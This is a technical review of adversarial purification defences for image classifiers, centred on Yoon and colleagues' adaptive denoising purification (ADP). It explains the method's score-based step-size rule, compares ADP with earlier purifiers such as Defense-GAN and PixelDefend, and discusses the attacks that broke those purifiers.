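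On test attacks with a limit of 16/255, the denoiser reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164 but did not help the classifier, whose accuracy was 13.8% with the denoiser and 14.4% without it. Liao and colleagues traced the remaining perturbation through the classifier's layers and found that it grew until, by the last layers, it was almost as large as the effect of the original attack. Pixel error is therefore a poor guide to whether a purifier has worked.

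They then measured the loss inside the classifier instead:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁.

Here x is the clean image, x̂ is the denoised image, and f_l gives the classifier's activations at layer l. Training changes only the denoiser's weights and uses no class labels. Liao and colleagues preferred the version that compares the classifier's final scores. It reached 69.2% accuracy on the same attacks and 76.2% on clean images, compared with 76.7% on clean images without a purifier. A related version won a public competition on adversarial defences in 2017, ahead of 106 other teams.

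The output images contained more pixel noise than the attacked images. The denoiser removed part of the perturbation but also added changes that pushed the classifier towards the right answer, so it didn't estimate the clean image. It also doesn't provide a score, because the connection to the score requires Gaussian noise and a squared error on the pixels. The denoiser worked nearly as well with a classifier it wasn't trained for as one trained for that classifier. In front of a ResNet, it gave 71.7% accuracy on the attacks with a limit of 16/255, compared with 72.9% for a denoiser trained for the ResNet.

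Liao and colleagues called some of their tests white-box, but noted that the attacker in those tests did not know about the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%, compared with the 75.2% Liao and colleagues had reported. The attack could also make the system output any class the attacker chose. It needed neither BPDA nor EOT, because the denoiser is deterministic and easy to differentiate.

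### Searching a model of clean images

Defense-GAN and PixelDefend use generative models that learn what clean images look like without training on attacks or noisy images. At test time, both search for a plausible image close to the input.

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator G turns a short random vector z into an image, while a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones. Once the generator is good enough, the defender discards the second network. To purify an image x, Defense-GAN looks for the vector that solves

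min over z of ‖G(z) − x‖²

by gradient descent from several random starting points, and passes the best G(z) to the classifier. Unlike an autoencoder, it never copies anything from the input, and the classifier sees only the generator's work. Samangouei and colleagues expected the search to make gradient-based attacks difficult. The strongest attack in their tests on MNIST, which differentiated through the search, fooled under 5% of images for the strongest model and 30% for the most vulnerable one.

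Athalye and colleagues point out that this attack had no limit on the size of the perturbation and so should have succeeded every time. They suspected that differentiating through so many search steps had spoiled the gradients, and avoided the search altogether. They looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs by minimising

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is the attacker's loss. The gradient then passes through the generator only once. This succeeded on every image, with perturbations about 1.46 times as large as the undefended classifier required. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, since the generator can produce it exactly, and so Defense-GAN would in principle have no robust accuracy at all.

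In practice, Defense-GAN's gradient descent doesn't find the exact solution and moves these images elsewhere. Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked the actual system with BPDA and reduced its accuracy to 55%. The remaining robustness depended partly on errors in the search, so a better implementation might well be easier to break.

PixelDefend uses PixelCNN, a network that models an image one pixel value at a time:

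p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Each factor is a probability distribution over 256 possible values, so the product is a proper probability with no unknown normalising constant. To purify an image, PixelDefend goes through the values in order and sets each to the most probable value within ε of its value in the input image. This is a greedy search for the most probable image within the attacker's limit. It can miss that image because it never returns to a value it has set.

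Yoon and colleagues quote 82% clean accuracy for PixelDefend with an ordinarily trained classifier on CIFAR-10, and 61% accuracy under attacks on the classifier alone. The strongest attack by PixelDefend's developers reduced accuracy to 46% at a perturbation limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. They had dismissed an attack through both the purifier and the classifier because of the computation required and the vanishing gradients. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 9% using BPDA, in line with what Uesato and colleagues had found using SPSA. Athalye and colleagues also found that PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained classifier.

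Hoang and colleagues classify Defense-GAN as projecting images onto a surface of clean images, and PixelDefend and ADP as moving images towards higher density. Moving towards higher density is much simpler with a score network than with PixelCNN, because a single evaluation gives a direction for all 3,072 values.

### Denoisers as scores and as smoothers

Before ADP, Srinivasan and colleagues had already purified images by following the score of a denoising autoencoder. Yoon and colleagues describe their method as the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. This algorithm treats each Langevin step as a proposal to move from x to a new point x′, and accepts the move with probability

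min(1, [p(x′) q(x | x′)] / [p(x) q(x′ | x)]),

and otherwise stays at x. Here q(x′ | x) is the density for proposing x′ from x. The accept-or-reject rule corrects the error that comes from taking steps of finite size. The unknown normalising constant cancels in the ratio p(x′)/p(x). One can also obtain this ratio from the score, by integrating the score along the line between the two points:

log p(x′) − log p(x) = ∫₀¹ s(x + t(x′ − x))ᵀ(x′ − x) dt.

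Langevin dynamics draws random samples from the density, while PixelDefend searches for the density's peak. Other groups ran Langevin dynamics with energy-based models and usually needed more than 1,000 steps per image.

Denoisers were also useful for randomized smoothing, which requires a base classifier that can recognise images with heavy noise. Classifiers trained on clean photographs do this badly. In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman and colleagues put a trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier and smoothed the combination. The combined system keeps the guarantee that Cohen and colleagues proved, and the classifier doesn't need retraining.

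Saremi and Srivastava reached a similar design in the same year from Tweedie's formula. They trained a network φ so that −∇φ is the score of images with a given noise level σ. Their system adds noise to the input, replaces the noisy image y with the estimate

x̂(y) = y − σ²∇φ(y),

and classifies the result, with the usual majority vote over many noise draws. They call it an empirical Bayes smoothed classifier, because x̂(y) is the Bayes estimate of the clean image.

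They could work out the effect of the denoising step exactly in a simple case. Suppose that the data follow a Gaussian distribution around zero with standard deviation σ₀, and that the base classifier is linear, with the answer sign(wᵀx + b). The estimate is then x̂(y) = βy, with β = 1/(1 + (σ/σ₀)²), and the smoothed classifier gives the answer sign(βwᵀx + b). Its certified radius at x is

|βwᵀx + b| / (β‖w‖),

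where smoothing without the denoiser gives |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖.

In one dimension, let w = 1, b = 1 and σ = σ₀, so that β is one half. The denoiser then moves the decision boundary from −1 to −2. An input at 1 gains, because its distance from the boundary grows from 2 to 3, but an input at −1.5 changes class. If the boundary had been at 0, the centre of the data, the denoiser would have made no difference. In this example, the gain comes entirely from moving the boundary away from the bulk of the data, and inputs on the far side either change class or end up closer to the boundary. Saremi and Srivastava warn that the denoising step can carry an image across the decision boundary.

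The analysis doesn't extend to real images because they form many clusters, so the method was tested on MNIST. The base classifier was linear and had 92.18% clean accuracy. Smoothing alone certified 71% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 7% at a radius of 1.5. Adding the denoiser raised these figures to 88% and 56%. At σ = 0.6, only 26 of the 10,000 test images had a larger certified radius without the denoiser than with it. The noise level also limits the certified radius. With 100,000 noisy copies per image and a failure probability of 0.001, the largest possible radius is 3.81σ, which is 1.14 at σ = 0.3 and 2.29 at σ = 0.6. Only the stronger noise could therefore certify a radius of 1.5.

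Saremi and Srivastava's best results are provable accuracies of at least 95% at radius 1.0 and 81% at radius 1.5. These results depend on the classifier as well as the denoiser, because they replaced the linear classifier with a neural network and trained it against attacks that passed through the denoiser, using 16 PGD steps per attack. Certification took a million noisy copies per image. The best defence they found without a guarantee had robust accuracies of 85% at radius 1.0 and 80% at radius 1.5. At radius 2.0 it had 67%, while their method certified 57%. The comparison favours the defence without a guarantee, because its figures are only upper bounds. All these results are on MNIST, whose digits are far simpler than the photographs in CIFAR-10.

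### What ADP inherited and what it added

The table compares the purifiers as their developers designed them. For the smoothing methods, it gives the number of passes per noisy copy of the image.

| Purifier | Trained on | Noise levels | Passes at test time | Tied to a classifier | Random or deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder trained on attacks (2014) | Attacked and clean images | None | One | Through its training attacks | Deterministic |
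| Denoising autoencoder (2014) | Gaussian noise | One | One | No | Deterministic |
| MagNet, on CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | One | One | Only in two detectors | Random choice of autoencoder in one version |
| Guided denoiser | Attacked images | None; attack limits up to 16/255 | One | Through its loss | Deterministic |
| Defense-GAN | Clean images | None | Many search steps | No | Random starting points |
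| PixelDefend | Clean images | None | One value after another | No | Deterministic |
| Denoised smoothing | Gaussian noise | One per denoiser | One | Optional | Random noise on the input |
| Empirical Bayes smoothing | Gaussian noise | One per network | One | No | Random noise on the input |
| ADP | Gaussian noise | 232 | Several score steps | No | Random noise on the input, then deterministic steps |

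ADP's training on Gaussian noise, without attacks or a classifier, came from the denoising autoencoders and MagNet. Work on Langevin purification had already followed the score over several steps. Adding noise first and combining several runs is older still. In 2014, Gu and Rigazio averaged a classifier's predictions over 20 noisy copies of each image, though in an experiment without the autoencoder. Denoised smoothing and empirical Bayes smoothing later combined noise, a denoiser and voting. The score network came from Song and Ermon.

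Yoon and colleagues' contribution was to use a score network trained on many noise levels as a purifier. A denoiser trained at one level takes a step of fixed size, suited to that level. Their method, ADP, takes several steps and calculates the size of each from the current image. Unlike Langevin purification, it adds noise only at the start.

Saremi and Srivastava had partly anticipated the deterministic steps. They suggested that, after the denoising step, the image could follow the score of a much lower noise level, without added noise, until it settled at a peak of the density. They also suggested Langevin steps for the same purpose, but left both ideas to future research because of the computing time that certification would require.

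Because ADP takes several steps, its gradients may be unusable, a risk it shares with Defense-GAN and PixelDefend. A simple end-to-end attack like the one that broke the guided denoiser may therefore not test ADP properly. Yoon and colleagues recognised this and tested ADP against BPDA and several of its variants.

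## How does adaptive denoising purification clean an image?

ADP makes ten noisy copies of an image, cleans each copy with a few score steps and averages the classifier's outputs. Yoon and colleagues used two separately trained networks for their main tests on CIFAR-10. The purifier is an NCSNv2 with 29.7 million parameters, whose design adapts RefineNet, a network for dividing a picture into labelled regions. The classifier is a WideResNet-28-10, a standard 28-layer image network with 36.5 million parameters, trained only on clean images. Without a purifier, it classifies 95.80% of clean test images correctly, and 0% when PGD attacks it at the 8/255 limit.

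### The algorithm

For an input image x, ADP works as follows.

1. Add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to every pixel value, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. This gives the starting point x₀.
2. Move the image along the raw output of the score network, x_t = x_{t−1} + α_{t−1} s(x_{t−1}), without adding any fresh noise. ADP works out the step size α anew each time from how fast the raw output changes nearby, which takes a second evaluation of the network.
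3. Repeat step 2 until the image has taken T steps or the length of s(x_t) falls below 0.001.
4. Pass the cleaned image to the classifier and keep its softmax output, which assigns a probability to each class.
5. Do all of this for S = 10 independent draws of the noise, and answer with the class that has the highest average probability.

In symbols, the answer is

argmax_k (1/S) Σ_s [g(x_T⁽ˢ⁾)]_k,

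where x_T⁽ˢ⁾ is the cleaned image from run s and g includes the softmax.

ADP averages the classifier's probabilities over several runs. This can give a different result from a majority vote, because confident predictions count for more than nearly even ones. Suppose three runs give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.45, and "dog" has the rest. "Dog" is more probable in two of the three runs and would win a vote, but the average for "cat" is 0.60, so ADP labels the image "cat".

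Yoon and colleagues varied the number of purification runs that ADP averages under a BPDA+EOT attack. Robust accuracy rose up to ten runs and then levelled off. Lee and Kim later tried the same averaging on diffusion purifiers, which also add noise and then remove it with a trained network. Their attack passed gradients through a shortened version of the purifier. In one setting, averaging over 40 runs raised clean accuracy by 8.17 points but hardly changed robust accuracy. Averaging ten runs in ADP may therefore improve clean accuracy more than robustness against a strong attacker, although Lee and Kim did not repeat this test on ADP.

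The stopping threshold of 0.001 probably has no effect in practice. On images with Gaussian noise, the raw output has a length of about 55, which is 55,000 times the threshold. Yoon and colleagues describe the rule in two ways, so anyone reimplementing the method has to choose between them. Their pseudocode stops when the score's length falls below the threshold, but their main text stops when the step size α does. Since α is 0.05 times ADP's estimate of the remaining σ, the second rule would end a run once that estimate dropped below 0.02, which is much easier to reach.

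They also leave the maximum number of steps T unspecified. Croce and colleagues give it as ten, and Lee and Kim as eight. But the two groups measured almost the same robust accuracy against attacks that used gradients through the whole defence (33.7% and 33.5%), so the difference seems to matter little for that result.

### Training the gradient directly

The main alternative in 2021 was an energy-based model, a network that gives each image a single number E(x), its energy. Low energy means high probability:

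p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z.

The score of this density is −∇E(x), so a purifier can get it by backpropagating through the energy network. Researchers usually trained such models by maximum likelihood, which adjusts the weights θ to make the training images as probable as possible. The constant Z also depends on θ, and its derivative turns into an average over the model's own images. The gradient for training is

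E_model[∇_θ E(x)] − E_data[∇_θ E(x)].

Following the training gradient lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the model generates. Each training step needs a run of Langevin dynamics to generate those images.

Yoon and colleagues argue that this trains the wrong quantity. A purifier uses only the gradient of the energy, and a network can learn the energy accurately while getting its gradient badly wrong. In one dimension, for example, an energy with an error of 0.01 sin(1000x) is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by 10. DSM trains the vector that the purifier will follow, by comparing the network's output with the direction of the clean image at every training step.

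This gives good reason to expect DSM to do better, but doesn't prove it. Maximum-likelihood training also uses the energy gradient, because Langevin dynamics follows it to generate the model's images. If the gradient is badly wrong, those images will be unrealistic, and training will make them less likely under the model. DSM also learns accurate directions only for the noisy images it trains on, which don't include attacked images.

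The argument also assumes that a purifier works by denoising, meaning that it brings the attacked image closer to the original. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) tested this assumption on several diffusion purifiers by measuring the ℓ2 distance to the clean image during purification. On CIFAR-10 images attacked at the 8/255 limit, every purifier's output was further from the clean image than the attacked input was. ADP could easily do the same, because the attack has a length of at most 1.74 and ADP begins by adding noise with a length of about 13.9. It would have to remove seven eighths of that noise just to get as close to the clean image as the attacked input was.

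Purification may still work, since pixel distance is a poor guide to what a classifier will do, as Liao and colleagues found with their guided denoiser. Yoon and colleagues instead plotted the classifier's internal features in two dimensions as an attacked image was purified. The features started far from those of clean images and moved towards them. This is only an illustration, because the plots cover a single image and the method used to flatten the features (t-SNE) distorts distances. If this pattern holds more widely, the purifier restores the features the classifier responds to without restoring the picture itself. However, DSM measures errors in pixels, so it doesn't directly train the purifier to restore those features.

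### Leaving out the Langevin noise

Because ADP adds no fresh noise during its steps, Lee and Kim call its update a deterministic version of Langevin dynamics.

The deterministic update should clean an image faster than Langevin dynamics, because it adds no fresh noise. In a 3,072-dimensional image, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 13.9. A deterministic step that removes 5% of it leaves a length of 13.2. A Langevin step of the same size has α = 0.05σ² and also adds fresh noise √(2α) z, which has a standard deviation of 0.316σ and a length of 4.4. Two random directions in this many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the total length is √(13.2² + 4.4²) = 13.9, and the image is as noisy as before.

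Langevin dynamics draws samples from the density whose score it follows. At a fixed noise level, that is the density of noisy images, so the samples are noisy even when the method works correctly. A purifier that leaves out the fresh noise can make progress from the first step, but nothing guarantees where it ends up. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their update may not converge, though convergence is not really the aim with ten steps or fewer.

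One experiment on CIFAR-10 tested both design choices. It compared a network trained with DSM and an energy model trained by maximum likelihood, each with and without the fresh noise, and measured accuracy under a BPDA attack. Accuracy rose much faster with deterministic updates than with Langevin updates, which add the noise. The energy model gained only slightly from dropping the noise, and only in short runs, while the DSM network did much better. So the speed comes from combining DSM training with deterministic updates, and dropping the noise from an existing energy-based purifier would not have been enough.

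The experiment's weakness is that its attack, BPDA, only approximates the gradients. An attacker with the true gradients does far more damage to ADP. The comparison shows which purifier cleans up faster against the approximate attack, but not whether the same one would do better if the attacker differentiated each purifier exactly.

### The long-run alternative

The strongest energy-based purifier at the time came from Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*. The longer a Langevin run lasts, the less its end depends on its starting point, and the purifier uses this to remove the attacker's perturbation. The end must still depend partly on the starting point, or the image would lose its class too. Earlier energy models had robust accuracies of only 37.5% and 23.8% in the two cases that Yoon and colleagues list, even when the attacker ignored the purifier. Hill, Mitchell and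 Zhu changed the training so that the model stayed stable over long runs, and raised robust accuracy against such attacks to 78.91%.

That took 1,500 Langevin steps. Yoon and colleagues give the length of such runs as their main reason for looking for another method. In their comparison, both purifiers stand in front of a WideResNet-28-10:

| | *Stochastic Security* | ADP, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
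| Steps per run | 1,500 | About ten |
| Clean accuracy | 84.12% | 86.14% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 78.91% | 80.24% |
| BPDA+EOT | 54.90% | 69.71% |

Against an attacker who ignores the purifier, ADP is barely more accurate than the energy model, and its advantage is speed. The gap of nearly 15 points appears only under BPDA+EOT. That attack ran for 100 BPDA steps against ADP and 50 against the energy model, so the difference in length can't explain ADP's lead. A more serious problem is that BPDA's approximation may be better for one purifier than for the other, since ADP takes ten deterministic steps and the energy model takes 1,500 random ones.

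Run length remained a design choice for energy models after ADP. In *EBM Life Cycle*, Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) trained separate models for short, medium and long runs, using the short runs to generate images, the medium runs to defend classifiers and the long runs to model the density.

### Later evidence for fresh noise

More recent work on diffusion purifiers suggests that random denoising steps are more robust than deterministic ones like ADP's. A random sampler adds some fresh noise after each step, while a deterministic one adds none. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) varied the share of fresh noise and found that robustness rose almost in proportion to it. Its proposed sampler replaces all of the noise at every step and was more robust than both standard samplers. *NADD* (2026) adds extra noise during the denoising steps, up to about as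 much as the image still contains at that point, on the grounds that this noise helps remove the attack in the same way as the noise added at the start.

Lee and Kim got a less clear result. Against PGD+EOT at the 8/255 limit, with a moderate amount of noise at the start, robust accuracy was 44.8% with the random sampler and 37.2% with the deterministic one. When they doubled the number of noising steps, the random sampler reached 50.4% and the deterministic one 51.3%, a difference within the variation between runs. The random sampler's fresh noise seems to help most when the purifier adds less noise at the start.

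This is consistent with the finding that deterministic steps raise accuracy faster. A diffusion sampler lowers the noise level on a fixed schedule, so fresh noise doesn't keep the image equally noisy, unlike in the Langevin example. Randomness also increases the computation needed to attack a defence, and an evaluation that averages over too few draws will overestimate the purifier's robustness. In ADP, only the starting noise is random. Once an attacker has drawn it, the rest of the process is an ordinary differentiable function.

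### What the whole defence costs

Yoon and colleagues write that ADP purifies images "within a few steps", which is fair for a single run. But each step evaluates the score network twice, once at the current image and once a tiny distance away to set the step size, so S runs of T steps need 2·T·S evaluations. With T = S = 10, the defence needs 200 passes through the score network (160 with eight steps) and ten through the classifier.

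Croce and colleagues found that ADP took 176 times as long as the classifier alone. If the ten classifier passes account for 10 of that 176, each score network pass took about 0.83 times as long as a classifier pass, which is plausible for two networks of similar size. A single run without averaging would take between 17 and 18 times as long as the classifier.

The ten runs are independent, so a graphics processor with enough memory can do them at the same time. That shortens the wait for an answer but doesn't reduce the amount of computation. The steps within a run have to happen one after another.

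Ten steps is 150 times fewer than the 1,500 in *Stochastic Security*, and even all ten ADP runs together use fewer network evaluations than a single long Langevin run. But ADP isn't especially fast compared with the diffusion purifiers that followed. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced the purifier DiffPure, reports that one CIFAR-10 image took 10.56 seconds with the purifier and 0.055 seconds without it, about 190 times as long. The two ratios come from different code and different experiments, so they show only that the amounts of computation are of the same order. DiffPure's time goes to one long pass through many noise levels, and ADP's to ten short runs.

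### Other datasets

CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size as CIFAR-10's, but in 100 classes instead of ten. With σ still at 0.25, Yoon and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 60.66% for ADP and a robust accuracy of 39.72% under BPDA+EOT. The energy model from *Stochastic Security* had 51.66% and 26.10%, and the best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison had 61.01% and 28.88%. Yoon and colleagues present ADP's lead of almost 11 points in robust accuracy over that classifier as a large improvement.

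ADP's lead over the adversarially trained classifier on CIFAR-100 is doubtful. An adversarially trained classifier is a single network, so PGD attacks it with exact gradients, while ADP faced only the approximate gradients of BPDA. Exact gradients cut ADP's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about half, and a similar loss on CIFAR-100 would put it well below the adversarially trained classifier. Purification also lowers clean accuracy more on CIFAR-100. Without it, ADP's classifier gets 79.86% of clean images right, and purification lowers that by 19 points, twice the drop on CIFAR-10. The added noise probably hides more of the differences between neighbouring classes, which are often finer when there are 100 classes.

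The results on small greyscale images are weaker evidence of ADP's robustness. On MNIST, ADP had 98.07% clean accuracy and 96.41% robust accuracy against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. On FashionMNIST, which has pictures of clothes instead of digits, the figures were 93.19% and 86.62% with a limit of 8/255. In both cases, the attacker used PGD on the classifier alone, which is the weakest test of a purifier, so the results show only that ADP can clean up such attacks on other kinds of images.

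### Ordinary damage

Yoon and colleagues found that purification helps on average with the damaged images of CIFAR-10-C, but that the noise ADP adds at the start reduces the benefit. The table gives the accuracy for some kinds of damage and for all 15.

| Damage | Classifier alone | ADP without added noise | ADP with σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32.94% | 91.43% | 84.87% |
| Impulse noise | 46.37% | 71.26% | 84.08% |
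| Glass blur | 50.41% | 52.36% | 66.19% |
| Pixelation | 77.52% | 77.76% | 82.53% |
| JPEG compression | 77.76% | 77.74% | 83.21% |
| Fog | 87.94% | 87.85% | 62.99% |
| Low contrast | 75.21% | 75.07% | 48.04% |
| Average of all 15 | 71.89% | 80.49% | 77.45% |

Their explanation is that noise can drown out an attack because the attack has to stay within a limit, whereas ordinary damage can be of any size. This accounts for damage that the noise fails to cover, but not for the drop of about 25 points in accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images. A more likely reason for that drop is that these images contain only faint differences between light and dark. Noise of a fixed strength hides more of a faint picture than of a strong one, and the score network can't restore what the noise has hidden.

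The added noise helps with impulse noise, glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. Like an attack, these corruptions disturb fine detail but leave the overall picture intact, so the added noise can cover them in much the same way.

A purifier is the wrong choice if ordinary image damage is the only concern. Without one, a classifier trained on AugMix-altered images averages 88.78% accuracy on the same test, which is higher than any version of ADP, and it uses a small fraction of the computation per image.

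## How is the size of each step chosen?

The raw output of NCSNv2 gives the direction of the clean image but almost no information about its distance. Yoon and colleagues therefore have ADP estimate the remaining noise by moving the image a tiny distance along the output and measuring how much the output changes.

### The trial step

Suppose that, close to the current image x_t, the density looks like a Gaussian with centre μ and width σ_t. Its score is −(x − μ)/σ_t². The raw output is σ_t times the score, so

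s(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/σ_t.

A step of size α moves the image to x_{t+1} = x_t + αs(x_t). Putting this point into the formula gives

s(x_{t+1}) ≈ (1 − α/σ_t) s(x_t).

The score network's output falls to zero at the centre. Yoon and colleagues want every step to shrink this output by a fixed fraction λ, which requires a step size of α = λσ_t.

The same relation also provides an estimate of σ_t. At a trial point x′ = x_t + δs(x_t), with a very small δ, the output should be (1 − δ/σ_t)s(x_t). Taking the inner product with s(x_t) and dividing by ‖s(x_t)‖² gives

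1 − s(x_t)·s(x′)/‖s(x_t)‖² ≈ δ/σ_t,

and therefore

α = λδ (1 − s(x_t)·s(x′)/‖s(x_t)‖²)⁻¹.

Yoon and colleagues set λ = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁵. (In their pseudocode, the formula for the step size uses the image that the step is about to produce. It has to be the image before the step.)

The step size α is proportional to σ_t, not σ_t², because the network's raw output already contains one factor of σ. A network that returned the score itself would need α = λσ_t². The trial step adjusts for this scaling automatically. Multiplying the output by a constant c divides α by c, so the image moves exactly as far as before.

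In optimisation terms, ADP takes one twentieth of a Newton step. A full Newton step along the same line would have α = σ_t and land on the centre of the Gaussian at once.

The rule is also useful when the density is wider in some directions than in others. If σᵢ is the width along axis i, the trial step measures a weighted average of 1/σᵢ, where each weight is proportional to the square of the network's output along that axis. The output tends to be largest along the narrow axes, so these usually dominate the average and keep the step short.

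### What a 5% step achieves

With a width of 0.25, the rule gives α = 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. The raw output has a length of about 55, so the first step moves the image by about 0.69, which is 5% of the length of the added noise (13.9).

If the Gaussian keeps its width, every later step also removes 5% of the remaining displacement. Eight steps leave about 66% of it, and ten leave 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Removing 99% would take 90 steps. Even reducing the noise to the length of a full 8/255 attack would take 41 steps. By this calculation, ADP would pass very noisy images to its classifier.

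### Where the Gaussian assumption breaks down

The example with two data points at −1 and +1 shows what happens when an image lies between two peaks of the density. With σ = 0.5, the raw output at y is (tanh(4y) − y)/0.5, so we can calculate ADP's step exactly.

| Position y | Estimated width | Position after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.622 |
| 0.4 | 1.26 | 0.466 |
| 0.34 | 6.92 | 0.711 |
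| 0.1 | −0.21 | 0.094 |

At 0.6, the estimate is close to the true noise level of 0.5. Nearer the middle, the output falls more slowly along the path, so the estimated width and the step both grow. At about 0.33, the output stops changing and the formula divides by zero. Below that, the output gets stronger as y moves towards +1, so the denominator is negative and the step goes backwards, towards the least probable point between the two peaks.

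Newton's method has the same weakness when used to search for a maximum. Yoon and colleagues' pseudocode doesn't cap α or check its sign. The estimate averages over the thousands of directions in a photograph, so a negative α should be much rarer than in one dimension, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

### A perfect network would break the rule

A more serious problem comes from how NCSNv2 is trained. The derivation assumes that the output shrinks as the image gets cleaner. But NCSNv2's training favours an output of the same length, about √D = 55.4, at every noise level. Along a straight path to the clean image, a perfect network's output would be

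s(x) = −√D (x − μ)/‖x − μ‖,

where μ is now the clean image itself. Its length and direction stay the same until the image arrives. The outputs at x_t and x′ would then be identical, the denominator would be zero, and the step would be infinitely long.

This is an inference from the training loss that Yoon and colleagues don't discuss, and how much it matters in practice depends on how close the real network is to the ideal. Suppose the output's length is proportional to r^q, where r is the distance to the clean image. The derivation assumes q = 1, but a perfect network has q = 0. The trial step covers a fraction δ/σ of the distance and reduces the output's length by a fraction qδ/σ, so the rule gives α = λσ/q. Each step then removes λ/q of the remaining noise.

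| q | Noise removed per step | Noise left after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 100% | None |
| 0.025 | 200% | 100%, after jumping from side to side |

For smaller values of q, the image moves further away with every step. So a moderate failure of the assumption helps, because it makes ADP faster, and only a nearly perfect network would make ADP unstable.

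Research on blind denoisers, networks that receive a noisy image without its noise level, suggests that small values of q are realistic. Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026), in *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, prove that the best blind denoiser's average over possible noise levels concentrates on the true one if the images have far fewer effective dimensions than pixel values. If k is the number of effective dimensions and d the number of pixel values, the expected squared relative error in 1/σ² is of the order of

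1/d + k²/d².

They also trained two networks on 80 × 80 pictures of faces and bedrooms, identical except that only one received the noise level as an input. The two removed noise equally well, so the network without that input must have estimated the noise level from the image almost perfectly.

Sahraee-Ardakan, Delbracio and Milanfar (2026), in *The Geometry of Noise*, explain that a network's correction shrinks to zero as the image becomes clean if the network predicts the clean image, but not if it predicts normalised noise. They prove that a noise-predicting network amplifies errors in the estimated noise level when it isn't given the noise level as an input, and they use this to explain why deterministic image generation with such networks fails badly. Their analysis covers image generators, not purifiers, but NCSNv2's raw output is a noise prediction of this kind.

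Rounding errors could make the problem worse. The denominator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, and neural networks usually use single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. With σ = 0.25 and q = 1, the denominator is only 4 × 10⁻⁵. With q = 0.1 it shrinks to 4 × 10⁻⁶, and the rounding errors that build up inside a large network might noticeably change the step size.

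### What the accuracy figures imply about the steps

Yoon and colleagues don't report the step sizes that their rule produced, but their results suggest that the steps removed more than 5% of the noise on average. At 5% per step, ten steps would reduce σ only from 0.25 to 0.15. The Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has a σ of at most 0.10, and without a purifier their classifier gets only 32.94% of those images right. ADP's clean accuracy is 86.14%, and averaging ten runs is unlikely to account for such a difference.

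Either the steps were much larger than 5% of the remaining noise, or ADP took many more than the ten steps that Croce and colleagues give. Larger steps seem more likely, given what blind denoisers can do. With q around 0.2, for example, ten steps would bring σ down to 0.014. Yoon and colleagues have released their code, so running it with a trained network and printing α at every step could settle the question.

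If this is right, ADP's rule works partly because its assumption is wrong. A step with λ = 0.05 then doesn't remove 5% of the noise, and the same λ could have quite a different effect with another score network. Yoon and colleagues say the rule works well without much tuning of λ, but they used the same kind of network throughout.

### Hand-tuned steps

Yoon and colleagues found that adaptive steps don't work well if ADP adds no noise to the image first. For their attacks on that version, they tuned the step sizes by hand on validation images, but they don't give the values. They say in a footnote that they used one constant step size when tuning, to keep the search manageable, but they mention a schedule in the main text. Their comparison of ADP with and without added noise therefore changes both the noise and the step rule.

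They don't explain why the adaptive rule fails here, but the reason may be that the network never saw noise below σ = 0.008454 in training. When an image is closer to clean than that, the network's output has to shrink, as the Gaussian assumption requires, and the rule gives α = 0.05 × 0.008454 ≈ 0.0004. Even with an output length of 55, ten steps of this size would move the image by at most 0.23, far less than the 1.74 of a full 8/255 attack. The output does seem to be shorter near clean images. When Yoon and colleagues used its length to detect attacks, they set the threshold at 25, and most clean images fell below it.

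Their results on CIFAR-10-C seem at first to contradict the claim that adaptive steps need added noise. There, the version without added noise averaged 80.49% with what were apparently adaptive steps and 80.09% with fixed ones. But the adaptive steps gained their lead on images that were already noisy:

| Damage | Classifier alone | Adaptive steps | Fixed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32.94% | 91.43% | 90.28% |
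| Shot noise | 47.78% | 91.07% | 89.55% |
| Impulse noise | 46.37% | 71.26% | 68.81% |
| Brightness | 94.43% | 94.44% | 94.49% |
| Fog | 87.94% | 87.85% | 88.09% |

Neither rule made much difference on the images without noise. This is consistent with the adaptive rule taking tiny steps there, but doesn't prove it, since the fixed steps did no better.

For the network trained on AugMix-altered images, Yoon and colleagues give the actual schedule. It has ten steps that fall exponentially from 0.08 to 0.0008, each about 60% of the one before. In the units of the raw output, a step of 0.08 removes noise with σ = 0.08, if the output has its usual length of 55. The ten steps together could remove 0.199. (Taking off a set amount of σ in this way is also how one would approximate the probability-flow ODE in small steps.)

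The steps shrink to limit overshooting. If the network's output keeps its full length right up to the clean image, the last step will overshoot it, and the next output will point back with the same strength. With a constant step size α, the image would keep jumping back and forth, possibly by as much as α per pixel value. Shrinking the steps to 0.0008 reduces the jumps to a fifth of one level on the 0 to 255 scale.

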